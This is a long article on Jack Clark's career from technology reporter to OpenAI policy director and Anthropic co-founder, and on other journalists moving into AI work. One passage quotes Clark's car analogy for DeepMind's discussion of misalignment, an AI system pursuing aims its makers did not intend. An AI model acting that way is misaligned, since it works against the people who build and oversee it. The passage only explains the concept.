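# From Technology Journalism to AI Labs and AI Policy: Jack Clark's Path

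## Jack Clark's career from The Register to Anthropic

Jack Clark is an English-born former technology journalist and one of the seven founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He reported for The Register, a technology news site, and for Bloomberg. In 2016 he left journalism for OpenAI, then a small research nonprofit, and at the end of 2020 he left OpenAI with the group that set up Anthropic. He has been Anthropic's head of public benefit since March 2026. He has also written Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, since 2016. His career raises the question of whether other reporters could do the same, and readers may wonder how it affects reporters' independence when a company they cover is also a possible employer.

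OpenAI and Anthropic are AI labs, companies or institutes that build advanced AI models. Much of Clark's work at both has been in AI policy, which covers research, advice and advocacy on how governments and companies should handle AI. People also do this work in governments, think tanks and charities, so a reporter can move into it without joining a lab. Movement between an industry and the bodies that watch it is called the revolving door. The term usually refers to regulators, but here it applies to the press. The concern is conflict of interest, in which a private interest could bias someone's professional judgement, whether or not it does. Such interests include the hope of a job and equity, a share of ownership in a company, whose value rises and falls with the company's. As a founder of Anthropic, Clark holds a good deal of equity in it.

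### From English literature to the AI beat

Clark finished a degree in English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia in 2009, according to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. It describes him going from university to The Register and then to Bloomberg. Roush (2014) reported in *Bloomberg hires Clark for San Fran bureau*, published by the trade site Talking Biz News on 4 August 2014, that Clark had spent the past 19 months at The Register in San Francisco, which puts his start there around the beginning of 2013. Before that he had worked for ZDNet, another technology site, and as a freelancer.

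At The Register, Clark covered data systems, cloud networks and computer systems, the technology that lets large companies store information and run software across many machines at once. Engineers call these distributed systems. A biography at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank where Clark later held a fellowship, describes him as "the world's only distributed systems reporter", which is presumably his own joke but gives a fair idea of how narrow his beat was.

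Bloomberg hired Clark to replace a reporter who had moved to Germany, and he covered Oracle, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce, which all sell technology to other businesses. He took on AI later, and his bylines show that he was covering it by the autumn of 2015. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015), dated 27 October, described how Google had for some months been passing a large share of its search queries to an AI system. By 2016 he was covering Google, AI and Amazon's cloud business. The new beat was closely related to the old one, since AI models need data centres to train in, but his editor remembers him constantly pushing to write about AI when few people at Bloomberg or anywhere else were asking for it.

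### Leaving Bloomberg in 2016

There are two accounts of how he left, and at first sight they do not fit together.

In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, Barr (2025), Clark's editor at Bloomberg, recalls Clark asking him to go for a walk and then telling him he was quitting to join OpenAI. Barr said this was a terrible idea, because Clark had a fairly stable job on the Big Tech team, while OpenAI seemed to have no particular direction and no way to support itself beyond asking Elon Musk for more money. Barr also admits to a selfish motive, since Clark was good at covering Google and AI and Barr wanted to keep him. According to 字母榜, Clark later recalled fellow reporters emailing to warn him that he was making the worst mistake of his life.

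The other account is a private message exchange. On 2 August 2016 Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg colleague, asked Clark whether he had left the company. Clark said yes, and that he would announce something publicly soon. He was taking "a couple of months to study AI properly" and would then leave journalism for something else connected to AI, though he did not name OpenAI. He wrote that he was doing this because "AI is more important than anything else" and he had decided to optimise for it. Weisenthal read the exchange aloud ten years later on *Odd Lots*, the podcast he co-hosts, and The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

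Clark probably left Bloomberg both to study and to take a new job. On 5 August 2016, Roush (2016), in *Bloomberg tech reporter Clark leaves SF bureau*, quoted an email in which Clark promised more news the next week. On 16 August, Clark announced on Twitter that he was joining OpenAI. According to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion* (2016), he would start within a few weeks and intended to study machine learning and drive tractors in England before then. He also told his newsletter's readers that he would start within a few weeks. The study period was therefore a gap between two jobs, and he would have started at OpenAI in September or October, depending on whether it lasted weeks or a couple of months.

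The message is better evidence for the date and for the reason Clark gave, since he wrote it at the time, before he could know how things would turn out. Barr was writing more than eight years later, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, and Clark's success made the story of the bad advice he ignored more appealing to tell. But Barr had talked with Clark about where he was going. If Barr remembers correctly, Clark had settled on OpenAI before he resigned, and the promises of an announcement, to Weisenthal and then to Roush, also suggest this. This matters to a reporter thinking of copying Clark, because he seems to have quit with a job waiting and spent a few weeks preparing for it, which is much less risky than quitting with nothing lined up in order to read research papers.

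The day Clark left Bloomberg is slightly uncertain. He told Weisenthal on 2 August 2016 that he had left, but Roush (2016), in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*, wrote on 16 August that he had left "last week". Most likely he had given notice by the first date and finished working his notice by the second. The last article on his Bloomberg author page, which 字母榜 reproduces, also dates from August 2016.

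### OpenAI: from communications to policy

OpenAI was a nonprofit, less than a year old, that promised to develop AI openly and for the benefit of humanity. Its sponsors included Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Business Insider put their backing at more than $1 billion. Even with that backing, Barr had reason to worry about money, because OpenAI's few rich sponsors were not a source of income and could change their minds. Some time after Clark arrived, OpenAI's *Team update* put the staff at only 45 people.

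Clark was an unusual hire for OpenAI. The company announced him in a list of new staff that included a former member of Google's AI research group and a programmer who had won the international olympiad in computing. Clark later said that Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, had taken a risk on him too. As Strategy and Communications Director, he was responsible for community outreach, policy, communications and strategy. He told his readers that the job was basically "explaining AI to the world", meaning to journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else who was interested. Much of it would have been familiar to reporters who had moved into corporate communications.

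Clark's job grew, and he later became policy director, though Barr does not say when. In 2019 OpenAI chose to release GPT-2, a model that generates text, in stages because it feared that people would misuse the full version. Clark took part in that decision. According to a profile by 字母榜, he later argued that an organisation cannot claim responsibility for AI's effects on society if it publishes a model and then walks away. The profile also cites a report in The Atlantic that Altman offered the rapper Kanye West private test access to GPT-3, the next model in the series, in 2020, and that Clark, by then policy director, blocked it. This suggests how much his role had changed since 2016, when OpenAI hired him largely to explain its work to outsiders, as he could now stop something its chief executive wanted to do.

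Clark took on policy roles outside the company. In 2017, he became a founding member of the AI Index, a Stanford University project that tracks AI's progress with data. He also testified to the US House science committee at a hearing on the social and ethical implications of AI, according to CSET.

### The split of December 2020

The fullest account of Clark's departure from OpenAI is Kevin Roose's report in The Atlantic of 29 September 2026, for which he interviewed more than 150 people. 龙 summarised it for Chinese readers in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In December 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, announced at an all-staff video meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving to start a new lab. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. Then the screens of all seven went black as OpenAI cut off their email and remotely locked their laptops.

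OpenAI had some warning of the departures. The seven had been planning in a private chat group and gave their negotiations with the company the code name "The Divorce", according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary. When those talks failed, the two sides discussed the terms of a separation: how many staff Amodei could take, how long each side should refrain from poaching the other's people, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

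Amodei had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, especially Altman, over a series of disputes going back to 2017. One concerned a fundraising plan to auction rights in OpenAI's future technology to governments, though a spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had never considered selling such technology to any country. Clark gives a milder explanation for leaving. He has said that he and Amodei were nearly always on the same side of internal arguments, and that if he stayed he would spend half his time arguing instead of working. He does not insist that his side was right, and thinks it may take another ten years to find out. He has also said that founding Anthropic was much easier than giving up journalism, which makes sense because he left OpenAI in 2020 with six colleagues who shared his views, whereas he left journalism in 2016 alone and against the advice of nearly everyone he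 worked with.

### Anthropic: from head of policy to head of public benefit

Clark was Anthropic's head of policy for most of the time since the company began work in 2021. Axios (2024) referred to him by that title in January 2024, and he still uses it in *About*, the biography on his website. He was also a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, from 2021 to 2024.

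Clark became Anthropic's head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, the launch date given in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Institute studies how powerful AI affects society and publishes its findings. Anthropic formed it from three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, and in one project used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in practice, and Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy. Newer projects forecast AI progress and study how AI will affect the legal system. The Institute started with around 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and early recruits included Anton Korinek,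 an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind.

On the same day, Anthropic put Sarah Heck, who had worked at the payments firm Stripe and at the White House, in charge of public policy, Clark's old field. Her team works on subjects where Anthropic says it has "defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls, the transparency of AI models and the effect of data centres on household energy bills. A policy team like this tries to persuade governments of positions it already holds, while the Institute is meant to investigate questions and publish the answers even when they are unflattering. On *Odd Lots*, Clark contrasted this approach with that of the technology industry, which he said had typically told only optimistic stories about what it built.

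The work seems well suited to a former reporter. In January 2024 Axios asked Clark what he would write if he still covered AI, and his first idea was a story about what people are trying to do with it, which is roughly what the Societal Impacts team now studies. One of the Institute's publications began much as a news story might, when Clark returned from leave in February 2026 and felt that the whole company was working differently. He and his colleagues then looked at the data and found that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2024. No newsroom could have obtained that figure without the company's help. Anthropic presents this access as an advantage of the Institute, saying it has information that only the builders of such systems possess, and calls what the Institute will do with this information "reporting", though the Institute's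 staff work for the company they are reporting on.

Clark is still involved in policy and, as a founder, still speaks for Anthropic whatever his title. On the same podcast, recorded on 17 June 2026, the hosts asked him about the US government's security concerns over Anthropic's newest models. He replied that "we" were in daily discussions about it, and described a company proposal for outside testing of AI systems. A week later Reason, a libertarian magazine, published an interview in which he discussed Anthropic's regulatory battles with the Trump administration. ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* lists him under the new title as a member of a commission on AI hosted by ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. On 17 October 2026 he gave a lecture in Bangkok at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where he told economists and officials that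 one human scientist might come to direct hundreds or thousands of AI scientists.

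## What Clark's work shows about the skills that transfer

When Clark joined OpenAI, he had an English degree, several years of experience reporting on data centres and corporate software, and no scientific training. He brought the ordinary habits of a good technology reporter: reading many documents and working out what they added up to, writing about them for people who hadn't read them, and getting experts to talk. He has kept doing this at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though nearly everything known about how he does it comes from Clark himself or from people who like him. The most useful record is *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a 2019 podcast interview with Clark and two OpenAI colleagues, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview took place before Anthropic existed, so Clark was not explaining that company's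 success in hindsight.

### Reading papers until a trend appeared

For two years at Bloomberg, Clark printed out old AI research papers, wasting "a lot of Mr. Bloomberg's printing budget", as he put it on *Odd Lots*, according to The Transcript Desk. Then he graphed how well computers recognised images and how well AI agents played Atari games, among other things, and found the same upward curve in vision, sound, video and game playing. He concluded that AI was a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, would find uses almost everywhere, and was at the very start of its development.

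Anyone with enough patience could have done this. AI researchers often test their systems on shared tests and publish the scores, so a reader can plot the scores by year without running any experiments. Rising scores in one field are weak evidence, because that field may simply have had one good idea. Rising scores in four fields with different specialists suggest a common cause. The cause was that researchers in all four were turning to neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and running them on faster chips.

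Clark says he saw the beginning of an exponential curve, which is probably more than the graphs could show. The early part of an exponential looks much like the early part of a curve that soon flattens, and some of these scores have a ceiling, since no program can recognise more than 100% of the images in a test. But he was right about the direction, and his August 2016 message to Weisenthal, that AI was more important than anything else, shows that he believed it at the time. The message does not mention any graphs, so the only evidence for the graphs is his own account. There is better evidence for his reading. Barr remembers asking him how to learn about AI and find better stories, and Clark often replying "just read the research papers". Barr came to think this was good advice.

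Clark gave a more general version of it in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that some real news comes from combining public facts to find something nobody had noticed, and gave the newsletter SemiAnalysis as an example. The stories he told Axios he would write if he were still a reporter are similar. One was about the craziest things a person could do with consumer AI products, and another was about whether the US government had the offices and funding to regulate the industry. A reporter could start on either without a source inside an AI lab. But this work takes time, and somebody has to pay for it. Clark told Cowen that when he wrote about databases, the reporters who wrote about Justin Bieber were subsidising him, because their stories drew the readers.

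The clearest example of the method is a story that Bloomberg never ran. AI papers often list the chips used in an experiment, a detail that matters mainly to people who want to repeat it. According to 字母榜, Clark noticed that the chips were Nvidia's and hardly ever those of its rival AMD. He pitched a story saying that Nvidia was in every AI research paper, but left Bloomberg before he could get it published.

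He has not said why the pitch failed. Tracy Alloway, who co-hosts *Odd Lots*, imagined an editor telling him "Okay, but we need a story", and that seems a fair guess, since he had noticed a pattern but had no event to report, such as a product launch or a lawsuit. "Every single" paper was surely an exaggeration, so he would have had to take a sample of papers and count. He would then have had to explain to Bloomberg's readers, many of them investors, why they should care. University researchers do not buy many chips, so being popular with them would have meant little for Nvidia's sales unless AI was about to become a large industry. His graphs were the reason to think that it was, and an editor who was not persuaded by them had no reason to be excited about the chips.

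Nvidia has since become the main supplier of chips for AI, which makes the pitch look brilliant. Clark is less likely to talk on a podcast about pitches that failed because they were wrong.

An observation like this is useful in AI policy work even when it isn't tied to that week's news. If one company supplies most of the chips, a government that wants some control over AI can seek it through that company. Brundage told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that managing computing power was possibly one of the steps that could address both the near-term and long-term risks of AI.

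The yearly reports of Stanford's AI Index are an even closer counterpart to the graphs. Clark gives his years with the Index as 2017 to 2024, so within about a year of leaving Bloomberg he was helping to produce for the public the kind of graphs he had been printing at work. Many people worked on the Index, and it is hard to say how much of it was his. The Index does show that people in AI policy wanted this kind of work.

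Clark also kept synthesising news, much as a journalist does in a news analysis. When 80,000 Hours asked what had changed in AI policy, he pointed to employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon who were protesting against the use of AI in drones and facial recognition, and to a bill on deepfakes (realistic fake images) from Ben Sasse, a Republican senator. He connected the two, saying that AI workers had realised they had political power just as politicians had realised that AI was something to legislate about. He expected this to bring significant changes over the next two years.

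### Import AI

In each issue of Import AI, Clark picks out some recent research, summarises it, says why he thinks it matters, and ends with a short piece of science fiction. Any science reporter chooses and summarises research. A news desk would usually give him less room to argue that a paper matters, and none for the fiction, which lets him describe how a technology might affect people's lives before there is anything to report.

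A passage from April 2025, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison on his website, shows how Clark argues that something matters. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had published its thinking about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. These risks included misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Clark asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper that listed "Car as an adversary" among its long-term issues. Asked what this means, Ford says it cannot rule out that a car might decide to start running over crowds of people, and calls this a long-term research challenge. The passage contains no new facts, but the comparison shows how odd it is for a company to say this about its own product. That helps both people who work in AI, who have read the word "misalignment" so often that they may no longer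 notice the oddness, and people outside the field, who may never have understood the word.

By Clark's own count, the readership is 70,000 people a week, though the figure does not show who they are. The biography that gives it is undated, but it mentions commitments that ended in 2024 and still lists him as head of policy, a job he gave up in March 2026, so the figure probably dates from between 2024 and March 2026.

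Some outside evidence suggests that the newsletter has made people trust Clark. In an interview with Politico, Clark said that people underrate how fast AI is moving. Willison (2025) wrote that he tends to ignore such statements, especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that the newsletter made him take Clark more seriously than many other sources. Other reporters also found stories by reading the newsletter, as Clark had once done by reading papers. A fragment of a news article, preserved among the comments on Clark's website, quotes him as the expert "who first flagged the paper in his weekly AI research newsletter". He was OpenAI's policy director at the time and was speaking in a personal capacity.

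In 2019 Clark recommended writing a newsletter to anyone who wanted to work in AI policy, though he warned 80,000 Hours that he was biased because he wrote one himself. Political staff in every country he had visited had told him that they needed more to read about AI. So he suggested covering one narrow subject and what it meant for policy, and mentioned Charlotte Stix's newsletter on AI in Europe and one on AI in India that someone at Harvard had just started. A colleague, Matthew van der Merwe, was writing a policy section inside Import AI. Clark thought that writing a newsletter would train the author's judgement, presumably because authors who choose which papers matter each week later find out how often they were right. He also thought it would help the author make friends among "the very people you may want to work with".

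His own career supports the second claim less than it seems to. He started his newsletter, Import AI, in 2016, the year OpenAI hired him, so it could not have been running long when he got the job. By then he already knew people in the field through his reporting. The newsletter has probably helped him more since.

The advice is also a little dated. Good summaries of AI research were scarce in 2019. In January 2024, Clark told Axios that "a ton of reporters" were now looking past the headlines, and AI models can now summarise papers. When Cowen suggested that an AI-written digest might soon be better than the original, Clark replied that people would still prefer media fronted by a person, even one who used AI to make it, and would pay individual writers they liked. If he is right, a reporter who starts a newsletter today has to offer judgement, because readers can get summaries elsewhere.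 But he also told Conversations with Tyler that he did not know what would happen to news that needs a lot of context at short notice, which is much of what reporters produce.

### Interviews, and working as a translator

Clark's reading also got him interviews. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders in December 2024, he recalled meeting Dario Amodei at a conference in 2015 and trying to interview him. He recalled Google's press office saying that he would have read all of Amodei's research papers. Amodei remembered that Clark had written a story about "Concrete problems in AI safety", a paper Amodei had worked on at Google. Barr tells this as a charming story about two old friends, but it also shows that Clark had covered his future co-founder's research closely enough for Amodei to remember it years later.

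The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said something similar. Many technology reporters asked him for interviews while he was a doctoral student at Stanford, and he kept answering only Clark, because Clark read the papers and asked deep technical questions. Karpathy added that he had hardly met anyone like him before or since. These remarks come from a paraphrase 字母榜 published in October 2026, and the wording may have shifted in translation. Karpathy is also not neutral. He was on OpenAI's founding team and stayed until 2017, when he left for Tesla, so he and Clark worked there at the same time. *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (杨, 2026) reported that he joined Anthropic in May 2026 and was still there in late July, so he was probably praising a colleague. Still, the detail about answering only one reporter is specific and fits with what Barr and Amodei remember, and a researcher with little time will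 favour a reporter who already knows the basics.

At OpenAI, the same ability became a large part of Clark's job. He told 80,000 Hours that there was "huge room for translators" in AI policy and that he was one. He said Askell and Brundage were producing the fundamental ideas, while he spent maybe half his time talking to people, trying to explain technical trends and their effects to policymakers.

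Clark thought technology companies usually did a bad job of explaining their technology to policymakers. They would send someone who "speaks policy", such as a lobbyist or a former politician, who relied on someone at head office to explain the technology. The lobbyist did not really know where the technology was heading, and the engineer did not know how laws were made. Clark would meet policymakers himself and describe the technology and where it might go over the next four or five years. Policy people plan over about that period, he said, but they rarely get a coherent technical description of what is coming.

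Clark demonstrated this in the same interview by explaining why OpenAI could train two seemingly unrelated systems with the same learning algorithm. One was a robot hand that could turn an object in its fingers, and the other played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map. The hand has 20 or 30 joints to move, and a Dota player has 10 to 20 main actions to choose from. The hand can feel friction but cannot perceive the whole shape of the object, and the player cannot see the whole map, so both have to learn about their surroundings by moving around. A congressional aide could follow this explanation without any mathematics. The aide would also learn the point that matters for policy, which is that one general method can produce abilities in several areas at once, and its inventors may not foresee which ones.

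Clark is the only source for how well the translating worked. He said it had been "very helpful for a lot of policy people", and his later invitations to testify and to advise the US government suggest that some of them agreed. Unlike a reporter explaining a company to the public, Clark was explaining AI to officials on behalf of a company that might one day want something from them.

### GPT-2 and the leaky lawnmower

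The three recorded the interview on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its decision not to release the full model. Brundage explained that part of the reasoning was the risk of large-scale misuse, because GPT-2 could write coherent text much faster than any human. Trained models are also easy to copy, so a lab that publishes one cannot expect to get it back. Brundage said that researchers had withheld models and code before. OpenAI was unusual in giving possible misuse as its reason and in trying to start a debate about whether other labs should do the same.

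Clark explained OpenAI's press strategy by comparing the company to a lawnmower maker that knows its mower sometimes drops a bit of oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers "would not lead their press strategy with: we've made a slightly leaky mower", he said, but OpenAI had more or less done that. OpenAI knew that reporters thought the risks of AI were undercovered, so it would offer them a way to write about those risks, along with "a character that's now animating that issue for you". He called this a hypothesis and hoped it would lead to a better public discussion.

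This framing reflects experience pitching stories to editors. A general worry that computers might one day flood the internet with fake text has the same weakness as the Nvidia story, because nothing has happened. A lab that builds a text generator and then refuses to release it gives reporters an event to cover and someone to interview.

Askell described the decision as honesty. She said OpenAI was not comfortable releasing the model and was telling people so and explaining why, so that even those who disagreed could see how it had decided. Her argument has considerable merit, because a company that wanted to mislead people could have quietly withheld the model or released it without mentioning misuse. Clark also probably would not have explained his press tactics on a public podcast if he had thought them shameful.

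But it was also skilled press management, and the lawnmower comparison makes the admission sound more damaging than it was. A leak is a defect in a mower, whereas GPT-2 was dangerous, if it was dangerous, because it was good at writing. When OpenAI told reporters that the model was too risky to release in full, it was also telling them that the model was impressive and that OpenAI was responsible enough to hold it back. Clark and his colleagues may have been sincere and still have known that this would make excellent publicity. Labs including OpenAI and Anthropic now often give new models to a limited group of users first, as 字母榜 points out, which suggests that the caution was more than a stunt, though a lab can also have commercial reasons for a limited release.

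### What he had to learn at the labs

Reporting helped Clark less with the parts of his job that went beyond explaining. He had to take part in decisions, such as whether to release GPT-2, while a reporter would only have had to describe the arguments. He also had to learn when to keep quiet. On *Odd Lots* he would not go into many specifics about Anthropic's talks with the government because they were still going on. His account of how badly engineers understand Washington and Brussels implies that he had learned how both places work, but he does not say whether he learned this before or after leaving journalism. He also learned something about research itself, since Barr notes that he has co-written several AI papers.

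The speed of AI's progress seems to have surprised Clark most. His graphs had persuaded him that AI would keep improving, but he calls himself a technological pessimist because he expected less dramatic improvement than some of his colleagues did. The Transcript Desk quotes him as saying that at OpenAI he was "repeatedly hit over the head" with what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, which is that fairly simple, general systems with more computing power keep beating specialised systems built on experts' knowledge. Clark could have read about this as a reporter, but he seems to have needed to watch it happen several times before he fully believed it. He was astonished when GPT-3 turned out as capable as OpenAI's researchers had predicted, and in 2026 he was still surprised that AI had taken over so much of the coding at Anthropic. In a 2025 talk summarised by 字母榜,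 he described phoning Amodei late at night or early in the morning, many times over the years, to say he was worried because Amodei's predictions had come true again.

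## Other journalists who made similar moves

Stuart Ritchie also went from explaining science to the public to working for Anthropic. He was an academic psychologist, wrote *Science Fictions*, a book about fraud and error in research, and became a newspaper science writer. He now works in communications at Anthropic, and Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter lists him as research communications lead. He has shared an advertisement on Bluesky for an economics writer to join his team, so he probably manages other writers.

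Like Clark, Ritchie kept an outlet of his own. He and Chivers were still releasing episodes of *The Science Fictions Podcast* most weeks in September 2025, on subjects such as brain training, dark matter and businesses that sell fake research papers. The newsletter had become a monthly list of links by the autumn of 2024, and the latest issue in Reletter's listing dates from that November. Import AI covers the industry Clark works in, whereas these podcast episodes had little to do with Ritchie's employer, which must make them easier to combine with the job. Ritchie is an imperfect comparison for most reporters because he had been a researcher.

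Bryan Walsh is a more ordinary case. He spent 15 years at Time magazine, covered the future for Axios and became a senior editorial director at Vox, where AI was one of his subjects. In August 2026 he left to be a senior editor and writer at Coefficient Giving, according to Roush's *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (2026). The organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety and policy work, among other causes. Dylan Matthews, also a Vox journalist, had moved there in December 2025. His job is grant-making (Coefficient Giving, *Dylan Matthews*), which is further from journalism than Walsh's, but the grants are for economic growth, not AI.

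As TechCrunch's AI editor, Kyle Wiggers had a beat closer to Clark's. Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, reported that Wiggers was taking a communications job but did not name the employer.

Shakeel Hashim left journalism and later returned to it. Talking Biz News reported that he left his job as a news editor at The Economist to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. It promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Hashim then became journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Fellowship, which supports reporters who cover AI. He now edits Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI whose parent organisation is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In *38.4* (Filan, 2025), an episode of a podcast on AI research, he discussed why AI journalism is short of money and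 why reporters and AI researchers see the technology so differently.

So a journalist can return to journalism, at least from a charity. But Hashim returned to a specialist publication, where knowing the AI safety world is an advantage. A general newsroom might have been warier of him, and a reporter returning from a lab's press office would probably have an even harder time.

### Survivorship bias

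These careers are limited as evidence because all of these people got the job. Judging a path only by those who succeeded on it is survivorship bias. If 200 reporters had tried to get into AI in 2016, and 199 had been turned down or joined start-ups that folded, Barr would still have had one former colleague to write about. That colleague gets the attention because of his wealth, as shown by the headline on the trade press version of Barr's story, *How a Bloomberg reporter became a billionaire* (Roush, 2025).

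The less famous cases have the same problem in a milder form. Trade sites announce new jobs, and they have no reason to mention a reporter who applied to AI labs but stayed in journalism. A proper test of how often such moves succeed would start with everyone who covered technology for, say, ten large newsrooms in 2016, find out who tried to leave for AI, and see where they are now. Nobody seems to have done this. Clark's case and the others show that more than one journalist has made the move, but not how likely an attempt is to succeed.

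Clark's wealth is an even worse guide than his career to what other journalists can expect, because it comes from co-founding Anthropic rather than taking a job there.

### What labs ask of writers, and what they pay

Job advertisements don't depend on anyone's success, but they describe the person a company hopes to find, and it may hire someone different.

The best fit for a reporter is probably Anthropic's Member of Editorial Staff job, which the company advertised in June 2026. It wanted someone to write, edit and commission essays, explainers and profiles for general readers. Applicants had to know AI well enough to spot "what's new, what's overclaimed, and what's most interesting", and experience running a newsletter was an advantage. Clark would have been a decent candidate for this job in August 2016.

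Other positions at Anthropic also resemble newsroom jobs. The *Managing Editor* role calls for at least seven years in editorial operations or content management, ideally including time at a newspaper, magazine or publisher. The *Standards Editor* would maintain the house style guide. The *Engineering Editorial Lead* would spend less time writing and more time helping engineers produce good drafts. In November 2025 Anthropic was looking for a science communicator, and four months later it started a blog with features, practical guides and round-ups of the field, described in *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026).

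The role of Research Communications Manager at OpenAI is closer to traditional public relations. The manager prepares safety researchers for interviews, builds relationships with the journalists who cover them, and watches for risks to the company's reputation. A reporter would know about half of this work from dealing with the people who do it. But OpenAI wants seven years of experience in research, technology or safety communications, and it is unclear whether years of reporting would count.

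| Job | Advertised pay per year | Experience asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Editorial Staff, Anthropic | $295,000–$345,000 | A body of published or edited work |
| Engineering Editorial Lead, Anthropic | $255,000–$320,000 | 5+ years of editorial work |
| Science communicator, Anthropic (2025) | $200,000–$255,000 | A record of writing on technical subjects |
| Research Communications Manager, OpenAI | $185,000–$205,000 plus equity | 7+ years in communications |

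Journalism pays far less than AI labs do. Transformer offered $100,000 to $145,000 for a managing editor in 2025, while Anthropic's range for a staff writer starts at about twice the top of that. Senior communications jobs pay even more. *Big Tech is shelling out up to $1 million for new hires* (Lake, 2026) reports that OpenAI was offering up to $430,000 plus equity for two heads of communications, and that many such jobs require more than ten years' experience.

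One explanation in Lake's article is that AI has made good writing more valuable by filling the internet with poor writing. The people making this argument mostly sell communications services, but the salaries give it some support. Anthropic has some of the best writing software in the world and is still willing to pay a human $345,000 to write. A less flattering explanation, from Fortune (2026), is that the companies are trying to turn public opinion around. Fortune cites a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. A reporter who takes one of these jobs may write honest and interesting articles, but the company is paying for them because it wants people to think better of AI.

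### Training AI models

Some journalists have taken far less secure work in AI. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* interviews four freelance journalists whom technology companies paid to help train or instruct AI systems.

Darius Osborne could not find a staff job in a newsroom after university and became a data labelling analyst for Meta, checking AI-generated videos for errors. Osborne feels the job uses no journalism skills, but it pays enough for him to freelance in his free time. Khaleda Khan, another recent graduate, worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, correcting transcripts and tracing how the model had arrived at false claims about the news. Khan used reporting skills in the job and found many other writers there, but xAI did not renew the contract after six months.

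The other two were established freelancers. Bisma Farooq, in India, labelled data for Invisible Technologies, competing with other workers for tasks, and stopped because the work was exhausting and dull. Bettina Blass, in Germany, spent a year and a half writing the rules for a tool that turns press releases and police notices into news articles. Osborne and Khan earned more from AI than from journalism, while Farooq and Blass usually earned less.

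None of the four describes this work leading to an editorial or policy job at a lab, though four people are too few to show what is typical. They were helping to make a product, often one that might compete with them, and had little contact with the people who decide what a lab does. Clark was among those people from the start of his first job at OpenAI.

### Two studies of journalists who moved to public relations

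Researchers have more systematically interviewed journalists who moved into public relations, a field journalists have been joining for much longer. For *Once a journalist, not always a journalist?*, Koch and Viererbl (2019) conducted 17 semi-structured interviews with former journalists in Germany who had moved permanently into public relations. They distinguished reasons that pushed people out of journalism, such as poor working conditions, from attractive features of the new work that pulled them in. They also separated reasons concerning the rewards around a job, such as pay, from those concerning the work itself.

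The interviewees' old and new roles clashed. They still thought of themselves partly as journalists, who should report without bias, but their new job was to represent a client. They coped with this in various ways.

*The Turncoat Phenomenon* (Kester and Prenger, 2020) studied Dutch journalists who left to work in political communication for the government. Dutch journalists call such a colleague an *overloper*, or turncoat. Kester and Prenger found 88 of them by searching LinkedIn and other sites. On average, these journalists had switched in their mid-forties, after about twelve years in journalism. In 2017, Kester and Prenger interviewed eleven of them, nearly all former parliamentary or political reporters, for 60 to 80 minutes each. They stopped at eleven because interviews after about the eighth added little.

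The interviewees gave four main reasons for leaving: journalism had become more rushed and shallow, a ministry had approached them about a job, they wanted a change, and they were curious about what went on inside. One had watched organisations from the outside for fifteen years and wanted to know what happened in them. An AI reporter might feel the same about a lab. Nobody mentioned better pay, but most had been well paid as journalists. Kester and Prenger cite an American study from 1988 in which half of the journalists who moved to public relations did so mainly because of low salaries and bad conditions.

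The Dutch interviewees dealt with the clash of roles by behaving differently inside and outside the ministry. Inside, they asked awkward questions about policies, much as they had done as reporters, and some thought the ministry had hired them for this. Outside, they gave the ministry's account. One said, "I am honest, but not always totally complete." They were also annoyed with reporters who copied their press releases without asking anything, even though their job was to get those releases into the news.

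Kester and Prenger found that their interviewees held on to journalistic values. In the German study, by contrast, they report that the journalistic role faded over time. The two results may be compatible, since people can keep calling themselves journalists long after they stop behaving like them. Interviews can't settle this, because they record what people say about their work. Kester and Prenger also point out that people who have changed careers tend to justify the decision.

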